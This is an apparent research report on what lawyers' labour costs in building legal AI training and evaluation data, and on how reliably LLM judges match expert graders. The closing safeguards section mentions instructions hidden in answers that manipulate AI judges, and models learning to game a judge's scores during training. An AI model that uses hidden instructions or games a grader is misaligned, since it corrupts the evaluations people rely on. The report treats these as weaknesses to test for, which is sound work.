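| Hourly rate | One comparison | One rubric score | 100,000 comparisons, three lawyers each |
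|---|---|---|---|
| $55 (bottom of Mercor's general range) | $1.76 | $4.34 | $528,000 |
| $125 (JudgmentBench's value for lawyers recruited by Snorkel AI) | $4.00 | $9.85 | $1.2 million |
| $400 (top listing for civil rights attorneys) | $12.80 | $31.53 | $3.8 million |
| $1,000 (JudgmentBench's value for lawyers at large firms) | $32.00 | $78.83 | $9.6 million |

Yang and colleagues estimate that the lawyers' time for the whole dataset was worth $48,500, but they didn't spend that sum because many of the lawyers worked *pro bono*. The lawyers logged about 242 hours. Judging from the two hourly rates, those at large firms supplied only about 21 of these hours, which account for about 43% of the estimated value. If all the hours were valued at $125, the total would be about $30,000.

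Median times are also a poor basis for a budget, because a few slow judgments add a lot to the total. If every judgment in the study had taken the median time, the lawyers would have finished in about 170 hours. They took over 40% longer, even though the researchers left out 56 records of more than 30 minutes, some of which may have come from people who had left the screen. If the order for 100,000 comparisons overran by the same proportion, it would take about 13,600 hours and cost $1.7 million at $125 an hour. If the recruiter kept 35% of what the developer paid, the developer would pay $2.6 million.

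How carefully the lawyers read affects the cost even more than their hourly rate does. GDPval's graders averaged more than an hour per comparison. At that pace, the same order would take at least 300,000 hours and cost at least $37.5 million at $125 an hour, before the recruiter's share. Hiring lawyers at $55 instead of $125 saves 56%, but cutting the time per comparison from an hour to two minutes saves 97%. A developer with a fixed budget will therefore be tempted to ask for quick judgments.

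### Costs beyond the judging time

Writing the prompts also costs money. If each prompt takes a lawyer half an hour to write and supplies ten pairs of answers, the order would need 10,000 prompts. At $125 an hour, writing them would cost $625,000, about half as much as the judgments.

If 100 lawyers shared the 9,600 hours of judging, each would work 96 hours, and giving each of them ten hours of paid training would add $125,000 in total. If the developer then rejected a tenth of all judgments, including replacements, but still paid for them, filling the order would add about $133,000 to the judging bill. Checking the judgments also costs money, even when it finds no errors. Together, these assumptions, which are invented, raise the cost of the $1.2 million order to about $2.1 million before any checking or recruiter's share.

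Rubrics cost more up front than comparisons, because most of the work comes before the scoring. For each task on one Mercor project, contractors spent several hours writing a question, an ideal answer and a detailed list of criteria. At $125 an hour, a three-hour task costs $375, about as much as 94 quick comparisons. But the developer can spread that cost over every model it later scores with the rubric.

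### What CUAD and MAUD cost to make

Two well-known contract datasets illustrate the labour behind these costs. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset for teaching software to review contracts. Law students read 510 contracts and marked clauses in 41 categories, such as licences that can never be revoked, and experienced lawyers checked the quality. *MAUD* (Wang, Scardigli and colleagues, 2023) describes a companion dataset on merger agreements. Three law students labelled each item, and an experienced lawyer verified the labels.

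| | CUAD | MAUD |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 510 contracts | 152 merger agreements |
| Labels | 13,101 clauses | 47,457 annotations |
| Working time | About 3,100 to 6,200 hours, from the published assumptions | Over 10,000 hours |
| Published value, at $500 an hour | Over $2 million | Over $5 million |
| Value at $125 an hour | About $390,000 to $770,000 | Over $1.25 million |

The published values are estimates, though people often quote them as money actually spent. Wang and colleagues state that MAUD's 36 annotators were unpaid volunteers. The CUAD figure assumes that people reviewed each of 9,283 pages at least four times, taking five to ten minutes a page. Those assumptions give a range of $1.5 million to $3.1 million, so "over $2 million" is a reasonable middle figure, though Hendrycks and colleagues call it conservative.

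The $500 hourly rate is the weakest part of both estimates. A large firm might charge a client roughly that much for a lawyer's time, but the fee also covers the firm's offices, staff and profit. Law students did most of the labelling, and a developer could hire them for much less.

Even at $125 an hour, a MAUD annotation is worth about $26, more than the cost of six quick comparisons. Much of the expense of annotating contracts comes from reading text that needs no label. In CUAD, the labeled clauses make up only about 10% of a typical contract, but annotators have to read the rest to be sure they haven't missed any. Calpric's ninefold saving came from having crowdworkers label short passages that software had already selected.

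Students on both projects each trained for 70 to 100 hours before labelling anything, and CUAD's written instructions ran to more than 100 pages. At $125 an hour, the training would cost $8,750 to $12,500 per person. Few commercial projects could afford this unless the same people stayed for months.

CUAD's labels still weren't perfect. *LexGLUE* (2021), a set of tests for legal language models, leaves CUAD out partly because its labels seemed to need revisiting. For example, some labels for the parties to a contract contained only a company's name, while others included a whole phrase defining what the contract would call it. Models also scored very poorly on the task. But other researchers still use CUAD. *ContractEval* (2025) uses it to test whether language models can find risky clauses, and praises the quality of its annotations. Because CUAD is public and still in use after four years,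 its cost per use is far lower than its original price suggests.

Wang and colleagues also tested how much additional labels helped by training a small language model, RoBERTa, on different shares of MAUD. They scored it from 0 to 100 on how well it found correct answers without false alarms. Increasing the share of training data from 5% to 50% raised the score by 16.4 points, and adding the other half raised it by another 7.3. At $125 an hour, half of MAUD's annotation time would have cost over $600,000, so those last 7.3 points would have been expensive. RoBERTa dates from 2019, and current models may need far fewer examples for the same task.

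### Where developers find the lawyers

Most lawyers who do this work commercially seem to come through marketplaces. Mercor was founded in 2023 to match technology companies with engineers abroad, but changed direction when AI developers began asking for professionals who could produce training data. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor is valued at $10 billion and has about 30,000 workers, including lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths. That number doesn't show how many are lawyers, or which fields and states they practise in. Surge AI, valued at $25 billion in 2025, and the smaller company Turing compete for the same kinds of professional.

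Handshake began as a job site for college graduates. The Information reported that Handshake's annualized revenue from AI training had risen to nearly $1 billion, from $550 million in January 2026. PYMNTS reported that experts now make up 30% of participants at Prolific, a British company that supplies people for research and data work.

Demand comes from a few customers. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor's top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If one of them changes its plans, many contractors can lose work at once.

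Mercor's vetting is much quicker than CUAD's training. Applicants for its energy and property project take a skills test of about 15 minutes, and those who want attorney-level roles need an active US bar licence in good standing. Mercor also looks for people who can separate serious legal errors from matters of style. Holding a licence doesn't mean that someone can apply a rubric consistently. A 15-minute test can screen out people who don't know basic concepts such as easements, but it probably can't distinguish good examiners from mediocre ones.

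The working conditions can be unsettling. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") is a Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine. It follows a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who lost her marketing work to AI. An AI interviewer questioned her about her résumé. To take the job, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions, ideal answers and criteria. Managers called the company buying the work only "the client".

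The project paused two days after Katya started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. She had been saving for the deposit on a flat. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked until she had to sleep. Almost Social (2026), a blog that quotes the English feature, describes one worker asking how long the tasks would last and another wanting "to know whether I can sleep or not". Nobody answered, so the workers traded advice on staying awake.

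Katya isn't a lawyer, and one journalist's interviews can't show how common such treatment is. But lawyers work under similar contract terms. In the energy and property listing, Mercor engages everyone as an independent contractor and reserves the right to extend or shorten projects or end them early.

### Do these conditions make the judgments worse?

Lawyers' working conditions plausibly affect the quality of their judgments. A lawyer who has been reading indemnity clauses all evening may miss an exception in the last sentence, and one who fears the project will end overnight has a reason to hurry. When a project does end suddenly, the lawyers who spent weeks settling how to score borderline answers leave, and the next group has to settle the same questions again, perhaps differently.

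Secrecy about the client also makes answers harder to judge. A lawyer who doesn't know whether a chatbot is for tenants or for property lawyers can't tell how much explanation an answer needs or how serious a missing warning is. The developer could fix this by describing the intended users without revealing its own name.

Monitoring software that records screens may catch a contractor who defeats the purpose of hiring a lawyer by pasting the task into another chatbot. But it may also discourage contractors from stopping to think or look up a case, if they believe the software will count that as idle time.

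There is some evidence that payment methods affect the data, but it comes from crowdworkers, such as those who reused templates when Anthropic paid them per set of conversations. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers in their study may have compared answers quickly partly because they used shortcuts, such as choosing the longer one. Those lawyers weren't tired contractors working through the night, so the study can't show how fatigue or job insecurity affects the use of shortcuts.

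A developer could measure the effect fairly cheaply by giving lawyers some answers they had already judged and checking whether they contradict themselves more often late at night, near a deadline or after a rumour that the project is ending. Repeating 2% of an order of 300,000 judgments would cost about $24,000 at $125 an hour. The developer could also assign lawyers at random to hourly or per-task pay.

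### Confidentiality, conflicts and contracts

Unlike most other annotators, lawyers owe their clients a duty of confidentiality. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly every state follows in some form, a lawyer generally can't reveal information relating to a client's case without the client's informed consent. The duty continues after the case ends and covers far more than what the client said in private.

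Developers want realistic tasks, so a lawyer might base a prompt on a merger they worked on, in which the seller's founder hid a lawsuit from the buyer. Changing the names may not be enough if anyone in the industry would recognize the deal. The official comment on the confidentiality rule allows lawyers to discuss hypotheticals only when listeners aren't reasonably likely to work out who the client is or what the situation was. Combining several matters and changing their distinctive facts is safer, but it takes more time and may remove the unusual detail that made the problem worth testing.

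Mercor promises in its energy and property listing that the work won't involve confidential information from any employer or client, but its chief executive, Brendan Foody, was less certain in an interview. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports that most of Mercor's contractors used to work for law firms, banks and other secretive businesses, and some still have those jobs. Foody said the company instructs them not to upload documents from former workplaces, but conceded that "there are things that happen". He also argued that what an employee knows belongs to the employee. That may be true of a lawyer's general skill at drafting contracts, but not of what a client told the lawyer about a planned sale.

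Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), lawyers need a client's informed consent before they put information about the client's case into an AI tool that learns from what users enter. The opinion covers lawyers who use AI in their practice, but the same reasoning should apply at least as strongly to a lawyer who sells a prompt to a developer, since the developer is buying it to train a model.

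Conflicts of interest are harder to manage when the developer is anonymous. Suppose a lawyer's firm represents a newspaper that is suing OpenAI, and the lawyer spends weekends grading answers for an unnamed Mercor client. Grading answers doesn't make the developer the lawyer's client, but the lawyer's financial interest in the grading can still create a conflict if there is a significant risk that it will materially limit the work for the newspaper. A few hundred dollars might not create that risk, but $4,000 a month might. The lawyer can't judge the risk, or ask the newspaper to consent to it, without knowing who the developer is.

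A recruiter could run the check itself by asking each lawyer for a list of clients and opponents, but that list may be confidential too. It would be simpler to tell lawyers the developer's name under a non-disclosure agreement that lets them discuss it with their firm and the affected client. A lawyer who works at a firm may need its permission for outside work anyway.

Contractor status shifts some costs onto the lawyer. According to Clarkson Law Firm's *ai taskers and trainers*, employees in California have rights to a minimum wage, overtime pay, breaks and reimbursement of business expenses, and independent contractors do not. The firm brings claims for workers, so it has an interest in persuading them that they should be employees. A minimum wage matters little to someone earning $125 an hour, but reimbursement could matter to a lawyer who needs a legal database subscription. A week of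 unpaid waiting between projects also costs a lawyer more than it costs most people.

### Specialists in the right place

The hourly rate is also a poor guide to cost when very few people can do the work. The 51 lawyers in JudgmentBench were experienced, but mostly in litigation, business transactions, regulation and employment. The tasks all followed American practice and didn't cover criminal, family or immigration law. Another group of the same size and seniority might have no useful knowledge of deportation hearings.

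Suppose the developer spreads its 100,000 comparisons evenly over the 50 states and wants three local lawyers to judge each one. Each state then needs 192 hours of work, or 64 hours per lawyer. If all the comparisons are in a single field, such as housing, the developer needs 150 lawyers. If they cover ten fields and each lawyer handles one field in one state, it needs 1,500 lawyers, each working a little over six hours.

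The judging time still costs $1.2 million at $125 an hour, but training each lawyer for ten hours would now take longer than the judging and cost almost $1.9 million. Some lawyers could cover two fields or neighbouring states, which would reduce the number needed. A developer could also concentrate on the most populous states, but then a tenant in Wyoming would get answers from a model that no Wyoming lawyer had checked.

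## Can AI judges extend or replace lawyers' judgment?

An LLM judge can apply lawyers' criteria to far more answers than the lawyers could read, as long as they write detailed criteria and keep checking its judgments. It is a poor replacement for them when the criteria leave room for interpretation, or when a well-written answer is legally wrong. The evidence for both points comes from small studies, and some of the judge models are badly outdated.

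### How developers scale up a few hundred labels

Suppose a developer wants to check 10,000 chatbot answers about housing for unlawful advice. Lawyers write criteria and apply them to 300 of the answers. The developer has an LLM judge label the same 300 and adjusts the judge's instructions until its labels match the lawyers' closely enough. The judge then labels the other 9,700, and errors can enter at this or any earlier step.

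If the lawyers forget to include court deadlines in their criteria, an AI judge that only checks those criteria probably won't mark an answer down for omitting one. A lawyer reading the same answer might notice the omission.

The sample of 300 may contain too few serious failures to estimate how often the judge catches them. If one answer in 100 has a fatal fault, the lawyers will see only about three. The lawyers will also make mistakes and disagree, and a judge that copies their labels perfectly will copy their mistakes.

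Adjusting the instructions can make the judge look better than it is. A developer who tries 20 versions and keeps the best may have picked one that happens to suit those 300 answers. To check, the developer needs a second set of lawyers' labels that weren't used to choose that version.

When the judge labels the remaining answers, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose that 2% of the 10,000 answers are unlawful, and that the judge catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the lawful ones. It will flag 160 unlawful answers and 980 lawful ones. The judge labels about 90% of the answers correctly, but only 14% of its flags are correct.

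### Judges that came close to experts

*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of 649 Chinese legal questions, is one of the more detailed checks of this method. Legal experts wrote a reference answer and an average of 19 yes/no criteria for each question. An AI judge, Qwen3.6-27B, was used to mark whether an answer met each criterion. Three legal experts then applied the same criteria to six models' answers to 50 of the questions. On individual criteria, the judge's results matched an expert's 79% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.589.

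The researchers don't report how often the experts agreed with one another, so it is hard to tell whether 79% is good. The two experts who applied PRBench's criteria to answers in law and finance also happened to have a kappa of 0.589. The tasks differ, but the match suggests the judge may agree with an expert about as well as a second expert would.

Mistakes on individual criteria matter less when a developer only wants to rank models, because many of the mistakes cancel out. The judge ordered 90% of the pairs of models the same way the experts did, and three other judge models agreed with its order on about 99% of pairs. The judges seem to agree with one another more than with experts, but these figures exaggerate the difference. The experts ranked six fairly capable models, while the other judges ranked 18, including some so weak that any judge would have put them last.

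The experts' scoring cost about $1.50 per question per expert, or $221 in total. For each question, an expert apparently had to apply about 19 criteria to six answers, which is about 114 decisions. Even at $15 an hour, $1.50 pays for only six minutes, so some of the disagreement may come from experts rushing.

The AI judge replaced the experts' scoring, which was the cheapest part of their work. At their scoring rate, one expert could have scored all 18 models on the finished test for about $2,900. Writing the reference answers and criteria cost far more, at about $154,000 for 872 questions.

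Chen and colleagues dropped more than 200 original questions. They looked for questions on which a larger Qwen model failed to outscore a smaller one, repaired the criteria with an AI tool and expert review, and discarded questions that still didn't separate good answers from weak ones. This is a sensible way to find vague criteria, but it could also remove questions on which the larger model writes a more polished but less correct answer, and a legal test should keep those questions.

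AI judges have also graded some student exams well. Nagl reports that on 16 scripts from a German public-law mock exam, GPT-5's agreement with the instructor rose from 0.58 to 0.91 when it received the sample solution and the grading scheme. The human assistants' agreement with the instructor was also 0.91. On 71 criminal-law scripts, the same materials raised GPT-5's agreement only from 0.31 to 0.60. They lowered the agreement of the newer GPT-5.1, so a developer that updates its judge has to check it again.

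On Legal Research Bench, the attorneys' kappa with one another was 0.64, while AI judges from three companies had a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73 with the attorneys' majority view. Nagl warns that these figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the judges were better than the attorneys. If three attorneys are each right 85% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, any two of them will agree on about 75% of the labels, but their majority will be right 94% of the time. A judge that is also right 85% of the time will match that majority on about 81% of the labels, so it will look better than the attorneys despite being equally accurate.

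### High agreement with little discrimination

An AI judge can also reach high agreement with experts because the experts rated nearly everything highly. In *LP-Eval* (Xu, Lindholm and colleagues, 2026), two models wrote 100 short statements of legal rules based on decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A final-year law student and a research assistant with a doctorate in law rated each statement from 1 to 3 on qualities such as conciseness and fidelity to the source. They gave most statements the top mark on every quality.

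GPT-OSS, one of the models that wrote the statements, also served as a judge. Its agreement with the two experts was 0.91 and 0.93, compared with 0.94 between the experts. The measure used is less distorted than kappa by lopsided ratings. When the researchers removed the intermediate steps of the rubric and asked only for an overall score, agreement fell to 0.85.

The experts rated statements from well-established cases higher overall than those from recent cases (2.66 against 2.35), but GPT-OSS's ratings showed no significant difference. Most of the gap came from drafting, since the experts found the statements from recent cases wordier and more dependent on references to legal sources. They considered both groups almost equally faithful to the court's decisions. GPT-OSS's ratings therefore failed to reflect a real difference in quality, but this isn't evidence that it missed legal errors.

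Two other judge models, OLMo 3 and Saul, gave every statement full marks. Because the experts rated most statements highly, a judge that never criticizes anything would still match them most of the time. GPT-OSS's high agreement with the experts is therefore weak evidence that it could find a bad statement. A developer can test this by planting known errors in some of the answers.

### Polished judgments with the wrong law

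The Polish exam study, in which GPT-4o gave high marks to three failed judgments, shows how badly an AI judge can grade legal work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models in the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The written part required a judgment in an invented case. To pass, candidates needed at least 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors. The official examining committee graded the models' judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

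| Part of the grade | GPT-4.1: committee / judge | Claude 4 Sonnet: committee / judge | Bielik: committee / judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of legal provisions (30 points) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30 points) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Language and style (10 points) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| **Total (100 points)** | **37 / 88** | **30 / 90** | **8 / 85** |

GPT-4o's scores were fairly close to the committee's on language but far too high on law. Claude had cited articles that don't exist, and GPT-4.1 had, in the committee's words, "invented a problem not present in the case". GPT-4o also gave the three texts nearly the same scores. It awarded 85 points to Bielik, a small Polish model whose judgment lacked a proper header and contained almost no legal reasoning.

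The committee members admitted they too had found the judgments convincing at first glance. They gave low scores after reading closely and checking the provisions. They apparently knew they were grading AI. This may have made them stricter, as it did the Czech lawyers who rated two rental-debt documents, but citing a nonexistent article is an error whether a person or an AI does it.

The study used only one judge model and three texts, so it can't show how often judges fail like this. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably catch more of the false citations, especially with access to a legal database. The study is more useful as a test that every new judge should have to pass than as a measure of current judges' ability.

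### One examiner against two

The Thai bar exam presents a different problem because there was no agreed correct grade to compare the judges' grades with. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 essay answers. All the graders used the question, the official grading rules, a reference answer and the candidate's answer.

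The examiners and the models gave similar scores on most of the answers. The examiners disagreed on three answers to a question about when a company is bound by what its director does. The candidates had reached the right conclusion but relied on the general rule in the commercial code and didn't cite the exception that decided the case. One examiner gave the answers 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The grading rules award up to 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't specify which applies when an answer omits the deciding exception.

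Of the 26 models, 22 gave these answers average scores in or near the two lenient examiners' range. Three scored them between the lenient and strict examiners, and one, GPT-5.4 Nano, came close to the strict examiner's scores but did not consistently match them. The three models studied most closely all mentioned the missing provision in their explanations but treated it as a minor fault.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that the usual way of choosing a judge makes this worse. A developer that picks the model that agrees most with the panel's average will reject any model that shares the minority reading. The chosen judge's scores will be consistent, but they won't show that a qualified examiner would have failed the answer.

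The study used only three answers and three examiners, and a larger group of examiners might have sided with the strict one. But the pattern held across models of different sizes and prices from many companies. Newer models have since replaced the 2026 models tested, such as Claude 4.7 Opus and GPT-5.5 Pro, but greater ability may not change the result, because the models already had the legal knowledge. They would need to be told how much a missing provision matters, and only the people responsible for the exam can decide that.

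### When the cheap alternative is a model

Earlier studies examined whether a developer could save money by hiring crowdworkers instead of lawyers, but a developer today would usually consider a model first. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared models with crowdworkers on 14 political science tasks, such as deciding whether a speech is about taxes. The three researchers, who are doctoral students in political science and public policy, labelled 100 texts for each task, as did 13 models using the same written instructions. The researchers also recruited 165 crowdworkers, who each worked on one task.

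On the seven tasks where the students agreed with each other most, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with them. On the other seven tasks, the students' average alpha was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the models did on both groups of tasks.

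The crowdworkers labelled only 20 texts per task, and half of these were the ones on which the models had disagreed most, so the mix was harder than usual. The students had no practice round and didn't discuss difficult cases, so they weren't a trained team of annotators. None of the tasks required legal judgment. Still, crowdworkers no longer look like the obvious cheap option for labelling what a text plainly says.

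Nakamura and colleagues also found that the models and the students struggled with the same texts. On the better seven tasks, the models matched one student's label about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, and 66% of the time when they didn't. On one task, clearer instructions raised the students' agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64 and also helped most of the recent models. So a lawyer may improve the labels more by rewriting a vague criterion than by labeling another hundred answers.

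Crowdworkers are still useful for showing how ordinary customers read a chatbot's answer, because a model can only predict that.

Using a model as a judge also adds a risk that crowdworkers don't, because the judge may have learned the same outdated rule from the same web pages as the chatbot it is grading, and so confirm the mistake. A crowdworker may miss the same error because they have never heard of the rule, such as a filing deadline. According to research that Nagl cites, judges without a reference answer agree with experts only on questions they can answer correctly themselves.

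To save lawyers' time, several models can label everything and a lawyer can review only the answers on which they disagree. Nakamura and colleagues recommend using such disagreements to choose texts for human review, but for legal work this isn't enough, because models can agree on a wrong answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), groups of three models agreed almost perfectly after discussing their labels. Accuracy improved too, but the groups sometimes settled on a wrong label when one model had started with the right one. Tested individually, the study's general-purpose models matched experts on 80.5% to 86.5% of contract clauses but on fewer than half of the passages from court decisions. All of those models are now outdated, but agreement between models still doesn't guarantee a correct label.

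Lawyers should therefore also read a random sample of the answers the models agree on. Suppose the models agree on 9,000 answers and are wrong about 3% of them. A lawyer who reads only the disagreements will miss all 270 errors, but would find about nine of them by also reading 300 of the 9,000 at random.

### Correcting the judge's results

A random sample also lets a developer correct the judge's overall failure rate:

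corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + (lawyers' rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose an AI judge flags 4% of 10,000 answers. Lawyers read a random sample of 500 and flag 35 (7%), while the judge flagged 21 (4.2%). The judge's rate on the sample is 2.8 points below the lawyers' rate, so the corrected rate for all 10,000 answers is 4 + 2.8, or 6.8%. Nakamura and colleagues use a correction of this kind to estimate how many texts in a collection are ambiguous.

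The correction removes the judge's average bias, but it may not make the estimate much more precise. The lawyers' 500 labels alone would give an estimate of 7%, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. If the judge disagreed with the lawyers on 26 of those 500 answers, adding the judge's labels for the other 9,500 would reduce the margin only to about 2.0 points. If they disagreed on only five, the margin would fall to about one point.

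The correction also can't show which of the remaining answers are wrong. A company may need only the lawyers' sample to find out how often its chatbot breaks the law, but it needs a label for each answer if it wants to remove unlawful answers or use them for training. An AI judge saves the most work when every answer needs a label, but mistakes in its individual labels also do the most damage in that case.

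### Training on a judge's preferences

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, show how researchers can build a legal preference dataset without asking lawyers to choose between answers. They began with 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Experts had already written the questions and reference answers and matched each question to a passage from a guide to the law. From these the researchers built LEGALREWARDBENCH in four steps:

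1. They made six sets of passages for each question. Three sets contained the right passage among nine irrelevant ones. The other three contained only irrelevant passages, so a model should decline to answer.
2. Four models answered every question using each set, which produced 2,400 answers.
3. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled whether each answer attempted the question. For those that did, it also labelled whether the passages supported the answer, whether it was correct and whether it was complete.
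4. Software compared the answers to the same question and passages two at a time. If the right passage was missing, an answer that declined beat one that didn't. Otherwise, the first difference in the order of the labels decided the winner. The software discarded ties and kept 1,220 of 3,600 pairs.

The questions, passages and reference answers draw on the experts' knowledge, but no lawyer checked the 1,220 choices. Three other LLM judges labelled the same answers. On average, rebuilding the pairs from their labels kept the same winner in 92% of cases and reversed it in about 1%, so the choices don't depend much on which LLM judge made them. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show lawyers would make the same choices.

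The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train small models to score the preferred answer above the rejected one. Before training, Ministral-8B did this for 59.3% of the test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Training on the original legal pairs raised the figure only to 61.9%.

Answer length was part of the problem. The usual scoring method adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to each word or part of a word. These are never positive, so each extra word tends to lower the total, which favours short answers. The preferred answer was often short when the model should have declined and long when it should have answered fully. Accuracy rose to 81.8% after the researchers rewrote refusals and rejected answers to balance the lengths, and to 84.9% after they added general preference pairs. The lawyers in JudgmentBench seemed to favour longer answers,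 so length can distort preference data in either direction.

An LLM judge also labelled the test pairs, so the 84.9% figure measures agreement with that judge. A separate test on American housing statutes is better evidence because the correct answers came from another dataset. Ministral-8B improved from 54.2% to 70.4% on that test, mainly because it stopped scoring "yes" higher on almost every question. Its gain on bar exam questions was within the margin of error, and a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, barely improved on either test. The researchers measured how well the trained models scored answers, not whether they wrote better ones.

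### Safety data that missed ordinary crimes

The evidence on training is more discouraging for legal risk. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces EVIL, a test built from Chinese and American court judgments. A model rewrote the facts of each case as a first-person story, such as one told by someone smuggling rice. The researchers combined these stories with 50 unlawful aims that legal experts had helped define, such as preparing tools for a crime or inventing a defence afterward. This produced 5,747 prompts covering 269 types of offence.

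An LLM judge decided whether each response had helped the user break the law. GPT-4o, the most widely used of the ten models, gave safe responses to about 57% of the prompts in both countries. Llama 3.1 had the highest American score, 85%, but it mostly gave short refusals that didn't mention the law or suggest a lawful alternative. The few models analysed more closely were more likely to help with nonviolent offences than with violent ones. In the Chinese cases, they were also more likely to help with crimes that carry short sentences, which make up most of the cases courts hear.

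The researchers then trained Qwen-3 and Llama 3.1 on existing safety datasets. Training the models to imitate safe example answers made Llama 3.1 significantly less safe on both countries' prompts and Qwen-3 less safe on the Chinese ones. Preference training worked somewhat better, with modest gains for Qwen-3, but didn't improve safety consistently. All ten models in the study are now outdated, and current ones may respond very differently.

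Wang and colleagues suggest that the training material contains too much about violent and sensational crime and too little about offences such as illegal gambling. If so, examples from court records might work better. But they didn't train a model on such examples, so the study shows only that these general datasets didn't solve the problem.

None of these experiments measured how much a model gains from training on lawyers' own choices. Yang and colleagues collected lawyers' preferences for JudgmentBench but didn't train a model on them, and Franzone and colleagues trained models on an LLM judge's preferences. Collecting lawyers' preferences and training a model on them would not be very expensive. If three lawyers each spent ten minutes on every one of LEGALREWARDBENCH's 1,220 pairs, their 610 hours of work would cost about $76,000 at $125 an hour. Researchers could train one copy of a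 model on the lawyers' choices and another on the LLM judge's, then have different lawyers compare the two copies' answers.

### Safeguards for an AI judge

Nagl proposes seven safeguards for using an LLM judge on law exams. The last column of the table below lists what each safeguard still leaves to people or can't guarantee.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A rubric for each task that credits arguments and alternative solutions | The judge marks down a defensible answer | The examiner writes or approves the rubric and grades solutions that nobody foresaw |
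| Evidence for each verdict, which software checks | The judge relies on a passage that isn't in the answer | A real quotation may still fail to meet the criterion |
| Probes, meaning deliberately manipulated answers | Padding, fake authorities or hidden instructions raise the score | People have to think of new tricks |
| Repeated runs | The score changes from one run to the next | The judge may make the same mistake every time |
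| Calibration against independent human grades | The judge is too lenient or too strict | The human graders may disagree or share a bias |
| Logs | Nobody can reconstruct how an answer got its grade | Someone has to read them |
| An examiner who reads every script and decides | The judge proposes a wrong grade with confidence | Nobody has tested how reliably examiners correct such proposals |

The probes test for a real weakness. In one study that Nagl cites, instructions hidden in an answer manipulated rubric-based judges in 57% of attempts on average. A student would have to do this deliberately, but a language model trained with a judge's scores as its reward can learn whatever raises them without anyone intending it. Nagl found a similar problem in earlier work, where prompts that researchers had optimized to score well with a strict judge were fitted to that judge's tendencies and transferred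 poorly to others.

Models sometimes add up points incorrectly, so as a safeguard Nagl would have ordinary software, instead of the AI judge, calculate the total and convert it into a grade. The judge would also have to distinguish criteria that an answer fails from those that don't apply, those it is unsure about and those it couldn't check. For example, if a tenant asks about a written lease, a criterion about oral leases may be irrelevant, and an answer shouldn't lose points for leaving them out.

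With these safeguards, Nagl considers the evidence good enough to use AI judges for giving students feedback on practice answers and for comparing models in benchmarks. Where a grade counts, the AI judge may assist the examiner but not replace them. The examiner still sets the standard, decides how much each error matters, reads every script, and reconsiders the grade if the candidate objects.

German law requires much of this for exams that control entry to a profession. EU data protection law also generally gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An examiner who simply accepts a model's score may breach that rule, because the human review has to be meaningful.

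A developer doesn't need a lawyer to read every answer used in training, because a language model has no right to a fair grade. But people still have to make the decisions that an AI judge can't. In the Thai exam, someone had to decide whether an answer should lose two points or eight for a missing provision. For a tenant chatbot, someone has to decide whether failing to ask about an eviction notice is a minor omission or a reason to reject the answer. The AI judge will then apply that decision thousands of times.
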